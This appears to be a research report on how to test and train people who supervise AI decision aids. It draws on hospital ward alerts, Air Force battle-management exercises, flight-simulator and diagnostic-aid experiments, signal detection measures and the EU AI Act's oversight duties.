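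Planting errors is harder in a hospital ward than in an airport. A false "low risk" label could kill a real patient, so the hospital would have to use a fictitious patient or step in as soon as the nurse accepted the label. Even a harmless planted alert takes the nurse away from patients who need her. With one planted error per nurse per month, 30 nurses would need ten months to produce 300 trials. More frequent errors would speed up the test but make the nurses more watchful.

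### The Air Force's experiments

Field exercises use real staff and equipment, and they can include many people at once, which few simulators can. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of these exercises, called DASH, in which military operators plan battles with the help of AI tools. The commander of the host squadron said its mission is to test tools "under conditions that resemble real-world battle management", according to a Department of War article.

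The early results are mostly about speed. *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that machines in the second experiment produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. In the third experiment, AI systems made plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tools' plans were viable (*Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, DVIDS). People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) also reports faster decisions in a later battle-management experiment.

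None of these figures separates familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, or good advice from bad. They compare machines with people, so they don't show whether an operator can pick out the 3% of plans that won't work. That may be hard to do in seconds, with 30 times as many options on the screen. A tester could test this by giving the software the wrong fuel level for one aircraft and seeing whether anybody objects.

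The exercises also help to develop the tools. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes operators and software developers working on the same floor, so that feedback shapes the tools in real time. This is probably a good way to build a tool, but it makes the event a weaker test, because the software may change during the fortnight and the operators learn its weaknesses from the people who wrote it.

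### Joint Activity Testing

The Ohio State researchers have been developing their own method, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), testers must at minimum evaluate people and AI together, and do so across the range of AI performance, from strong to weak. Morey and colleagues want separate results for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe behind frequent small benefits.

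Testing people with only very good and very bad AI advice doesn't show how their performance changes in between. Suppose nurses score 90 out of 100 with strong advice and 40 with poor advice. If they score 65 with mediocre advice, their performance declines in step with the AI's. If they score 45, a modest decline in the AI causes nearly all of the loss, and the hospital should worry about small shifts as much as large ones. A system may also produce mediocre advice near the edge of its envelope, where its errors are less obvious.

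The method also varies how demanding the work is. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo explain that testers measure joint performance as the challenge increases, then use the results to try to anticipate how the team would handle untested situations. The testers plot performance against challenge and look for brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance. An invented example with two versions of the ward alert shows what such a graph can add.

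| Patients per nurse | Accuracy with version A | Accuracy with version B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 87% | 92% |
| 30 | 83% | 65% |

Based on the full results, version A is the better choice for any ward that sometimes gets very busy. A hospital that tested only on quiet days would buy version B instead.

Predicting performance beyond the tested range is riskier. Someone who had seen only the first two rows would have wrongly predicted about 90% for version B with 30 patients, and version A's performance could likewise collapse at 35. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry, lists such predictions among the method's advantages. The best evidence for the method would be a comparison of its predictions with what happened after organisations put the systems into use.

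Morey and colleagues, who developed the method, write that studying people and AI together takes considerable planning and expertise, and is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm. Analysing the results requires statistical training. They are writing software to create test cases faster and a guide to simpler analyses, so that teams can run the tests before a system becomes too expensive to change. In military testing, this work traditionally comes late in development, according to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*. DARPA's *EDGE*, an American military research programme, similarly seeks tools for designing and testing interfaces that let an operator adapt a system in abnormal situations. The tools are meant to be fast enough to use during design.

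Morey and colleagues also argue that testing AI together with people is currently the only reliable way to predict how the two will work together. They have an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see how a test without nurses could have predicted the nurses' errors. Testers who agree still have to make choices about method. *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, by Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues, discusses the benefits and drawbacks of 11 major ones.

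### Telling good judgement from general suspicion

The simplest measures are the overreliance rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, and the underreliance rate, which is the share of right advice that the person rejects. A tester needs both, because a nurse who rejects all advice would have an overreliance rate of zero despite rejecting all the right advice too.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate how well a person can tell wrong advice from right advice and how ready she is to reject advice in general. Let H be the share of wrong advice she rejects and F the share of right advice she rejects. The function z turns each share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Her sensitivity and response bias are then

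d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell wrong advice from right. A positive c means that she is reluctant to reject advice.

Suppose Anna rejects 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice. Her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0. Beth rejects 50% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice, which gives a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.82. They are about equally good at telling when advice is wrong, but Beth is more inclined to accept advice.

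Beth's habit works better in ordinary conditions. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, she responds wrongly 9.5% of the time and Anna 20%. If a change in conditions makes half of the advice wrong, Beth responds wrongly 27.5% of the time and Anna still 20%. A memo instructing Beth to trust the alert less might make her respond as Anna does, which would reduce her errors while the new conditions last but increase them afterwards. To raise her d′, the hospital would have to improve her knowledge or give her better information, such as the time of each reading.

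Knocton and colleagues used the same two measures to assess how well people found mines. They ran the software at two settings, both 83% accurate. One gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines, while the other gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Participants who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when the software gave more false alarms. Those who knew the false-alarm rate showed no significant change. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the effect, since accuracy was almost the same at both settings.

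### Time to notice and time to recover

When a fault starts at a known moment, the tester can measure how long people take to notice it and how long they take to restore normal performance. Both times should run from the start of the fault, because the patient's condition may worsen from then on. The tester also needs a clear sign that someone has noticed the fault, such as a phone call or a spoken remark. Eye movements are not enough, because many drivers on the Swedish test track looked at the obstacle and still hit it.

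Testers can easily leave out of the results people who never notice a problem. Suppose five nurses face a frozen screen for half an hour. Three notice after 2, 3 and 4 minutes, and two don't notice at all. If the tester leaves out those two, the average time to notice is 3 minutes, which makes the group's performance look better than it was. It is more informative to report that 60% noticed within the 15 minutes that the envelope allows.

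Testers can also measure workload. NASA's Task Load Index, a common questionnaire, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. A team that copes with 20 patients but reports being near its limit may not cope with 25.

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose 5% of the ward's patients are unfamiliar to the alert, and a test gives these results.

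| | Familiar (95% of patients) | Unfamiliar (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 90% | 80% | 89.5% |
| Nurses with the alert | 95% | 50% | 92.75% |

The alert raises average accuracy by more than 3 points but lowers accuracy on unfamiliar patients by 30 points. Among 1,000 patients, it prevents 47.5 errors on familiar ones and causes 15 on unfamiliar ones. The hospital may reasonably accept this if all errors are equally serious. But the alert does more harm than good if an error on an unfamiliar patient is more than about three times as harmful as an error on a familiar one.

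The average also depends on the share of unfamiliar patients, which can change quickly. The alert gains 5 points on familiar patients and loses 30 on unfamiliar ones, so its average effect is zero when one patient in seven is unfamiliar. A new nursing home or an epidemic could push the share above that.

For this reason, testers should also report worst-condition performance, meaning people's accuracy in the tested condition where they did worst. If accuracy within each condition stays the same, average accuracy can't fall below that figure, whatever the mix of tested conditions. The National Academies recommend something similar for machine learning itself. They want test data divided into scenarios, with the possible harm estimated for each, and models that keep the risk below a set tolerance over a range of possible mixes of scenarios.

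The lowest score can be misleading when each condition has few cases. If nurses' true accuracy is 80% in each of ten conditions, and the tester uses 20 cases per condition, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be around 65% by chance. The tester should repeat the lowest-scoring condition with new cases before concluding that the alert caused the low score.

### Sixty successes

If 60 nurses each face a frozen screen for the first time and all of them notice in time, the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, but can't conclude that nurses always notice. If each nurse had a probability p of failing, the chance that none of the 60 would fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is 4.9% and smaller when p is higher.

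To lower the bound to 1%, the tester needs enough nurses that 0.99ⁿ is at most 5%, which takes 299 nurses with no failures. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If one nurse fails, the tester needs about 470 in total.

Exposing a bad design takes far fewer people. On the Swedish test track, 28% of the drivers who had to act hit the obstacle. At that rate, the chance that ten drivers in a row would avoid it is less than 4%. Developers can therefore find the worst problems early with ten people and run the large test only on a design that has passed the small one.

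The Ohio State laboratory's studies usually have 20 to 30 participants, which can be enough to detect a large change in average performance. But even if all 30 people succeed, the failure rate could still be almost 10%. The nursing experiment reached 462 participants because enrolment was connected to a course activity, according to Ohio State University. Few hospitals could do the same with qualified staff.

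Giving each person many cases helps less than it seems to. The people behind *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each with different kinds of AI explanation, which makes 6,800 judgements. They found that written explanations led to overreliance. But judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another. If each of n people judges m cases and any two of one person's results have a correlation ρ, the nm results are worth roughly as much as

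nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty nurses with ten cases each produce 300 results. With a correlation of 0.3, these are worth about 81, and the bound is close to 4% instead of 1%.

### Surprise works only once

For ordinary errors, a tester can make up for this by giving each person more cases. That doesn't work for testing surprise, because people learn to expect the fault. Once a nurse has seen a frozen screen, she will check the clock on it for the rest of the session, and probably for the rest of the year. Each person can give only one truly surprised response, or a few if the faults are very different. A bound of 1% may therefore require about 300 different people, rather than 300 trials shared among fewer people.

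A hospital with 60 nurses on the relevant wards can't test enough people on its own, so it would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same system in much the same way. It would also have to test quickly, because nurses talk to each other and by the second week everyone would know about the frozen screen.

Testing each person on several faults gives more results from the same number of people. The tester could give each of 100 nurses a frozen screen, a set of swapped patient names and a thermometer stuck at 37.0°C, in random order. This produces 300 results, but only 100 for each fault, so even a perfect score bounds the miss rate for any one fault at about 3%. Because the order is random, the tester can also check whether nurses do much better on their third fault than on their first. If they do, they have become suspicious, and only the first results are a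 good guide to how they would perform on an ordinary night.

The first results may also be too good, because participants expect to be tested. A long stretch of uneventful work beforehand can make them less alert, as half an hour of flawless driving did on the Swedish track, but it makes every trial expensive. An artificial setting can also make people look worse than they are, which may have happened on that track.

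### Can anyone test for the unforeseen?

A designed test includes only conditions its designers thought of, so it may miss a real danger that nobody has anticipated. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that performance will be lower in real use than in a test because a data set is finite and the possibilities in the physical world are unbounded. They add that human supervisors are often ineffective at making up the difference. The National Academies also say that it is hard to anticipate how novelty may enter a system's operating conditions.

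The objection is right about the machine's errors, because no set of test cases can show how the ward alert will behave during a disease that doesn't exist yet. But a test of the supervisors only needs an event that *they* did not foresee. A tester who knows about the frozen screen can still measure whether a nurse notices that something is wrong, stops relying on the alert and finds another way to decide which patients to see. The nurse would need to do the same things if the problem had a cause the tester had never imagined.

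The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes work by Gorman and colleagues, who tracked the people and machines in a simulation before, during and after a disturbance. It calls such methods promising but recommends more research to develop and validate them.

The reply holds only if noticing one kind of surprise predicts noticing another. This may be false, since experience with one fault may not carry over to the next.

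Testers could check the assumption by giving the same people very different faults and seeing whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. They could also have one team improve the alert and its instructions using frozen screens and swapped names while another team writes new faults in secret, much as the weather researchers withheld strong cyclones from their model. If the improvements helped only with the faults the first team knew about, they would probably not help much with a real surprise. Even then, both teams might overlook the same kind of fault. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, had worked in smaller power cuts before hundreds of vehicles sent them at once.

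### The decision

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to accept the system because of a high average, such as 92.75%. For the ward alert, it might require that nurses do no worse with the alert than without it in any tested condition, allowing for chance, and that at least 95% of them notice a frozen screen within 15 minutes. Confirming the second requirement alone takes about 60 nurses, if all of them notice the frozen screen in time.

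A system that fails in one condition may still be worth using elsewhere. The hospital could narrow the envelope by switching the alert off for maternity patients, provided the software can recognise them and tells the nurse it has no prediction. It could also have the developers fix the fault. But Morey and colleagues warn against relying on such patches, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. They would put more effort into helping staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

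The hospital can keep collecting evidence after it starts using the alert. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the advice. If nurses on one ward suddenly start accepting every alert, they may have found that the alerts are always right, or they may be too busy to check.

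## What training prepares supervisors for unfamiliar conditions?

Training for unfamiliar conditions is best measured by how well people handle failures they did not practise. If tests show that only a third of the ward's nurses notice a frozen screen in time, a half-hour lesson on frozen screens would probably help, but the next fault may be a thermometer stuck at 37.0°C. Psychologists call the ability to apply training to new situations transfer, and it comes in degrees. A nurse may meet a practised fault on a different kind of night, two practised faults at once, a new kind of fault, or a disease nobody on the ward has seen.

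### Practising with an aid that fails

One obvious way to train supervisors is to let them experience the aid failing. Researchers in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis and a suggested response. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading appears only when she clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers can tell which ones she checked.

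Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students first practised finding faults by hand. They then learned to use a diagnostic aid, and were told that it could fail and that they should check it. They practised with the aid on 10 faults. For half the students, it raised no alarm for two of these, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew about the misses. For the rest, it handled all 10 correctly. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

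| | Met missed alarms in practice | Only heard the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Did not notice the first missed alarm in time | 18% | 80% |
| Did not notice the second missed alarm in time | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference between them at the first missed alarm is too large to attribute to chance. The difference had disappeared by the second missed alarm. The other group had apparently learned from a single failure on the job what the first group had learned during practice. A missed alarm on a ward could kill a patient, which is a good reason to let nurses experience their first one in a simulator.

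The practice didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Both groups had checked about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting earlier diagnoses, and about three quarters of the students followed the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people encountered wrong diagnoses during practice. They then checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check for faults more when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to judge an aid's alarms and diagnoses separately, even though both come from the same software.

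Bahner and colleagues conclude from this that training should include failures of every main function. A nurse who has practised only with missed alarms might check patients whose alarms are silent more often, but still accept "heart failure" as the diagnosis for the man with pesticide poisoning.

### Checking more and deciding better

How much people check is an incomplete measure of training. In the Berlin experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for students who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

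Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this with the same simulation in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, though 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings when they didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the final wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis. Six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but couldn't report them correctly, and three of those four said that a gas flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

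A hospital that scored its nurses on how many readings they opened would give those last five full marks. A better exercise would ask the nurse to say what each reading shows and whether it fits the suggested cause.

The second experiment also tested whether an early failure makes people less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Of these 44, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. This is the clearest sign in the Berlin work that experiencing a failure reduces wrong decisions as well as increasing checking. However, the result looks weaker when the students are divided by how long they had worked with the aid.

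| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit is in the top row. Manzey and colleagues emphasise that students who had seen a failure kept checking for the whole two hours (97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others), even as their trust in the aid recovered. The habit may well last, but the difference between 3 errors and 2 is too small to show that it was still preventing errors by the end. The early failure was also of the same kind as the later one and happened during the work itself, not in training.

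*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the same figures, apparently from the same group of 88 students, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that the students had to pass a test of their fault-finding skills before taking part, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the errors.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are consistent with this, because some students who had experienced a failure still followed wrong advice. But they suggest that the right experience can make such errors rarer, at least when the same kind of failure happens again soon afterwards.

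### Warnings and general courses

All the students in these experiments had been told that the aid could be wrong, but in one group that received only this warning, 80% were unprepared for the first missed alarm. The Swedish drivers who hit an obstacle had been told even more, in a class on their car's limitations.

A general course in AI literacy, which explains how models learn and why they make mistakes, also mostly gives people information. It could help a nurse understand why an alert trained without data from maternity patients is unreliable for a new mother. But the evidence on warnings gives little reason to expect that the course by itself would lead the nurse to question a plausible diagnosis during a night shift.

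Practice without failures may even weaken the warning. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who encountered no failures for two hours trusted the aid more over time, although they had been told to check every diagnosis. If the alert always works in the hospital's training room, nurses could leave more confident in it than when they arrived.

### Practice that pilots could not predict

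The best evidence of transfer comes from an experiment with 20 airline pilots in a Dutch flight simulator. They flew a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them had some experience with but did not fly professionally. When one engine loses power, the other pulls the aircraft into a turn and a roll. The pilot resists with the rudder and ailerons, which have less force at low speed. Below about 80 knots, these controls can't hold the aircraft against full power from the good engine, so adding power makes the turn and roll worse.

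All the pilots practised 14 short flights with an engine or rudder failure, about half an hour of flying in total. Ten had predictable practice. Before each set of flights, they were told what would fail and how to respond, and they practised the same kind of failure several times in a row. The other ten were told only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation after trying to deal with it once. They practised the failures in mixed order, on either side of the aircraft, at different moments and in different winds.

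The main test combined two kinds of failure that the pilots had practised only separately. At an unfamiliar airport with a short runway and a crosswind, the right engine slowly lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had shown the pilots how to land in that state, so they had to work out that they should keep their speed up or come in steeply with little power.

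Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which is the natural but incorrect reaction.

Before this test, the pilots had faced a fault unrelated to their practice, which the researchers included to check that the groups were otherwise alike. After take-off, the airspeed indicator read lower and lower while the true speed was normal. The pilots with unpredictable practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten pilots per group are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the results suggest that the practice taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with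 uneven thrust rather than a general skill of coping with surprises.

The difference in landings probably has two causes. First, a pilot who hears "left engine failure" before take-off practises only the response, while one who doesn't know what is coming also practises working out what is wrong. The Air France 447 crew failed at that step, and so did many of the Swedish drivers. Second, pilots learn which features matter when the side, the timing and the wind vary. If the left engine always fails, a pilot may learn "push the right pedal" instead of the principle behind it.

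Pilots took longer to identify some of the failures during unpredictable practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by performance in practice would have picked the wrong one. The experiment can't show how long the advantage of unpredictable practice lasts, because the test followed the practice almost immediately.

### Learning where a model fails

Instead of practising with failures, a supervisor can learn which cases a particular model gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which people worked best with models whose error boundaries were simple and predictable. An error boundary separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. "Unreliable for maternity patients" is easier to remember than "unreliable for women over 60 with low sodium, unless they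 take diuretics", and a boundary that shifts at random can't be learned.

If the boundary is too complicated to put into words, a teacher can use examples. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Mozannar and colleagues that finds groups of similar cases around a model's failures and teaches people with examples from those groups. On the ward, a nurse might see six patients whose risk the alert had badly underestimated and work out for herself what they had in common.

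Cabrera and colleagues tested short written descriptions of a model's weak spots. Their 225 online participants each labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. One group had no AI. A second had an AI and was told that it was 90% accurate. A third also saw a note beside 10 of the 30 items, giving the AI's accuracy on items of that type. Those 10 items came from two types on which the AI did much worse than usual.

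The notes could improve participants' accuracy in some situations, but they helped less when people could already see that the AI was wrong or when they didn't know the right answer themselves. The notes made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

This experiment did not test transfer, because the note appeared next to the item and nobody had to remember it or recognise a new kind of failure. Part of the improvement came from people relying more on the AI for items without a note, apparently because they took its absence as a sign that the AI was reliable. That was sensible in the experiment, where the researchers had chosen the weak spots and described them, but it is less sensible in unfamiliar conditions, where the AI may fail in ways nobody has described.

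An invented example shows how this could turn a benefit into a loss. Suppose the ward alert gives wrong advice on 25 of 50 maternity patients and on 95 of 950 others, and nurses reject 40% of wrong advice. The hospital then tells them about the maternity patients. They now reject 80% of the wrong advice on those patients, which prevents 10 errors. They become slightly more trusting elsewhere and reject only 35% of the wrong advice there, which adds about 5. So far the lesson has been worth giving. If a shift then triples the number of errors among the other patients, the extra trust adds about 14 errors, and the lesson does more harm than good. (This leaves out the benefit of rejecting less good advice.)

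A model update can also make what supervisors have learned about its failures out of date. Suppose developers retrain the alert on maternity patients from another hospital, and it now does well on them but is worse at recognising sepsis in patients on steroids. A nurse who learned the alert's old weaknesses will reject good advice about maternity patients and accept bad advice about patients on steroids. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis after each update and giving users new descriptions. They also explain that known weak spots are hard to fix because fixing one can create others, and the necessary data are often expensive or hard to get.

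When the patient population changes, a list of the software's weak spots may become wrong even though the software hasn't changed, and nobody has the data to make a new one. It should therefore help to teach supervisors why each weak spot exists as well as where it is. If a nurse knows that the alert is 50% accurate for maternity patients because it wasn't trained on data from such patients, she can ask whether it was trained on data from children or from patients on a new drug. No experiment described here has tested whether this kind of teaching helps.

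### Practice without the aid

A nurse who supervises an AI needs to be able to do the work herself as well as recognise bad advice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews how unused skills fade, and reports that mental skills and skills that demand accuracy fade faster than physical ones. It cites *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) as evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking that manual flight requires. In another study, of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew an approach by hand.

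The medical evidence is more worrying. A study at several centres examined colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI for other colonoscopies. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain some of the drop.

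People don't always lose a skill when they work with an aid. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students found faults by hand, then most worked with one of three aids, and finally all of them worked by hand again. The students who had used an aid improved at diagnosing faults about as much as those who never had one. They had checked more than 90% of the necessary readings before accepting a diagnosis, so they were still practising. But the students whose aid also carried out the repair did not improve at stabilising the system by hand as the others did. People also learned less in Bauer and colleagues' investment experiment, where they could simply follow the model. Checking advice properly may therefore help to preserve a skill, at least over a few hours.

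An organisation left to itself may not keep up enough practice. Gan and Gan mathematically modelled an organisation that pays for practice and training and bears the full cost of every error it misses. It can use an automated checker, which sometimes fails. As the checker improves, a skilled person catches fewer extra errors while the checker is working, so each hour of practice is worth less. The table shows what the organisation chooses and the share of errors it then detects.

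| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detected with checker | Detected when checker first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from a real organisation. The logic is still useful because skill declines in the model even though nobody is lazy or overconfident. The managers foresee the loss and accept it because the better checker lowers their total expected costs. A hospital that wants its nurses to cope when the alert fails has to make that a separate requirement.

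Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation must hold in reserve. They measure skill by the square of d′, because the squares add when sources of evidence are independent. If the hospital wants nurses working without the alert to spot 80% of deteriorating patients and raise false alarms about no more than 20% of the others, they need a d′ of 1.68, or 2.83 when squared. If people without special training would score 0.25 on the squared scale, the nurses' own skill has to supply the remaining 2.58.

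Now suppose the nurses lose 10% of that skill each month, and a refresher course that starts when the alert fails takes effect four months later. To still have 2.58 in the last month before it takes effect, they must start with 2.58 / 0.9³, or about 3.54. At the same false alarm rate, this means spotting about 87% of deteriorating patients on the day the alert fails. If they can spot only 80% that day, they fall below the requirement a month later, before the refresher can help. The 10% rate is invented, and real nurses would regain some skill by working without the alert.

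Gan and Gan propose three rules, modelled on those for American reactor operators. Staff should do a minimum amount of checking without the automated aid. They should regularly take a test without it, on cases whose right answers are known. Anyone who falls below the minimum should work under supervision before checking alone again. The minimum should depend on how many errors people need to detect, not on a fixed number of hours. Gan and Gan add that the test should use the cases people would face if the aid failed. If the aid fails because the work has changed, those cases will be unfamiliar.

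### A training sequence for the ward alert

The findings suggest a training course for the nurses who use the ward alert. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and its order is a matter of judgement.

| Step | What the nurses do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Learn where the alert is unreliable, and why | Mostly judgement. Notes beside individual cases helped online participants, but warnings alone did little |
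| Independent assessment first | Judge each patient before seeing the alert's figure | Judgement, with indirect support from students who kept their diagnostic skill by checking |
| Varied, unannounced failures | Work simulated shifts without knowing what will fail, or whether anything will | Evidence from students (same kind of failure) and pilots (new combinations). None from nurses |
| Fallback and escalation | Continue without the alert, and call for help | Judgement |
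| Debrief | Explain what they saw and what they took it to mean | Mostly judgement. Feedback was part of the practice that worked, but nobody tested it separately |
| Refresher | Work and take a test without the alert | Evidence that unused skills fade. How often to repeat it is judgement |

Half an hour is enough for the lesson on limits, which should cover the operating envelope and give a reason for each item, such as "the alert was not trained on data from maternity patients". Nurses should repeat the lesson whenever the developers update the software.

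For the independent assessment, each nurse writes down how worried she is about a simulated patient and what she thinks is wrong before she sees the alert's answer. This gives her practice and the instructor a record. A nurse who was right at first but changed her mind needs help resisting bad advice, while one who was wrong from the start needs to learn more about the disease. Lu and Yin found that people don't always stick to an answer they have written down.

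The simulated shifts take up most of the course. In one shift the alert might fail to go off for a patient who is bleeding. In another it might give the wrong cause, or freeze while the laboratory is running late. The instructor should vary the patient, the hour and the number of staff so that nurses don't learn to associate a fault with its setting. Some shifts should have no faults, and others should include a correct alert about a patient who looks unusual, because a course with only failures would teach nurses to reject every alert.

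Nurses also need to practise what to do once they stop trusting the alert. They have to decide who sees which patients, work out risk scores on paper, call a doctor, and tell whoever has the authority to switch the alert off. Experience with other remotely supervised machines suggests that practising these steps deserves time. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined research on autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. It recommends training operators in realistic simulators.

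Under the fallback plan, nurses can also be asked to call for help sooner than usual. In Gan and Gan's model, when the checker first fails, the organisation with the best checker detects 21.5% of errors if it tolerates false alarms in 5% of good cases, and 50.6% with the same staff if it tolerates them in 20%. Calling sooner means more unnecessary calls to doctors, so the doctors need to know about the plan in advance.

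In the debrief, the instructor should ask what a reading showed before asking whether the nurse looked at it. The four Berlin students who opened the right readings but misremembered them would have passed a checklist of which readings to open. The instructor can then name the principle behind the mistake, for example that a reading can be accurate but three hours old, and ask where else on the ward it might apply.

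For the refresher, nurses could work part of a shift without the alert, while a colleague watches its output in case they miss something serious. The hospital could do this every three months at first, then adjust the interval according to the results. It will need to pool the scores of many nurses to see a trend. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 cases with an error and 100 without leave an uncertainty of about 0.25 in d′, which in their example is too large to detect the loss of skill over a single period.

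To test whether the course prepares nurses for unfamiliar faults, the hospital should leave one kind of fault, such as the stuck thermometer, out of the training. It could randomly assign nurses to this course or to one of the same length in which the instructor announces every fault beforehand, then test both groups on the stuck thermometer without warning. With about 40 nurses in each group, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 30% notice the fault after the announced version and 60% after the unannounced one. It should test them again after six months with another fault they haven't seen, to see whether the training lasts, because the pilots took their test on the day they practised.

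## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act is binding, covers many sectors and requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. But European law does not explicitly require a hospital, for example, to test its nurses on frozen screens or train them with unannounced faults. Detailed rules for aviation are still proposals. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), has suggested questions that authorities could ask anyone who wants to introduce an AI system.

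| | EU AI Act | EASA's suggested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Advice to aviation authorities |
| Covers | High-risk systems, including many medical devices | AI in aviation |
| Must someone test the system outside normal conditions? | Partly. It must withstand faults, and the provider must consider foreseeable misuse | Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? |
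| Must someone test the person and the system together? | Not explicitly. People must be able to oversee the system effectively | Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations? |
| Must supervisors train for failures? | They must have the "necessary" training, which the Act does not define | How does the applicant address alerts, override and training? |

### Which systems, and from when

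The Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Most duties fall on the provider (the company that develops the system), and some fall on the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

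The duties for systems on the list were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed systems and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July 2026, before the first original deadline, according to the National Law Review. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording. The Omnibus did not amend Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, or Article 26 on deployers.

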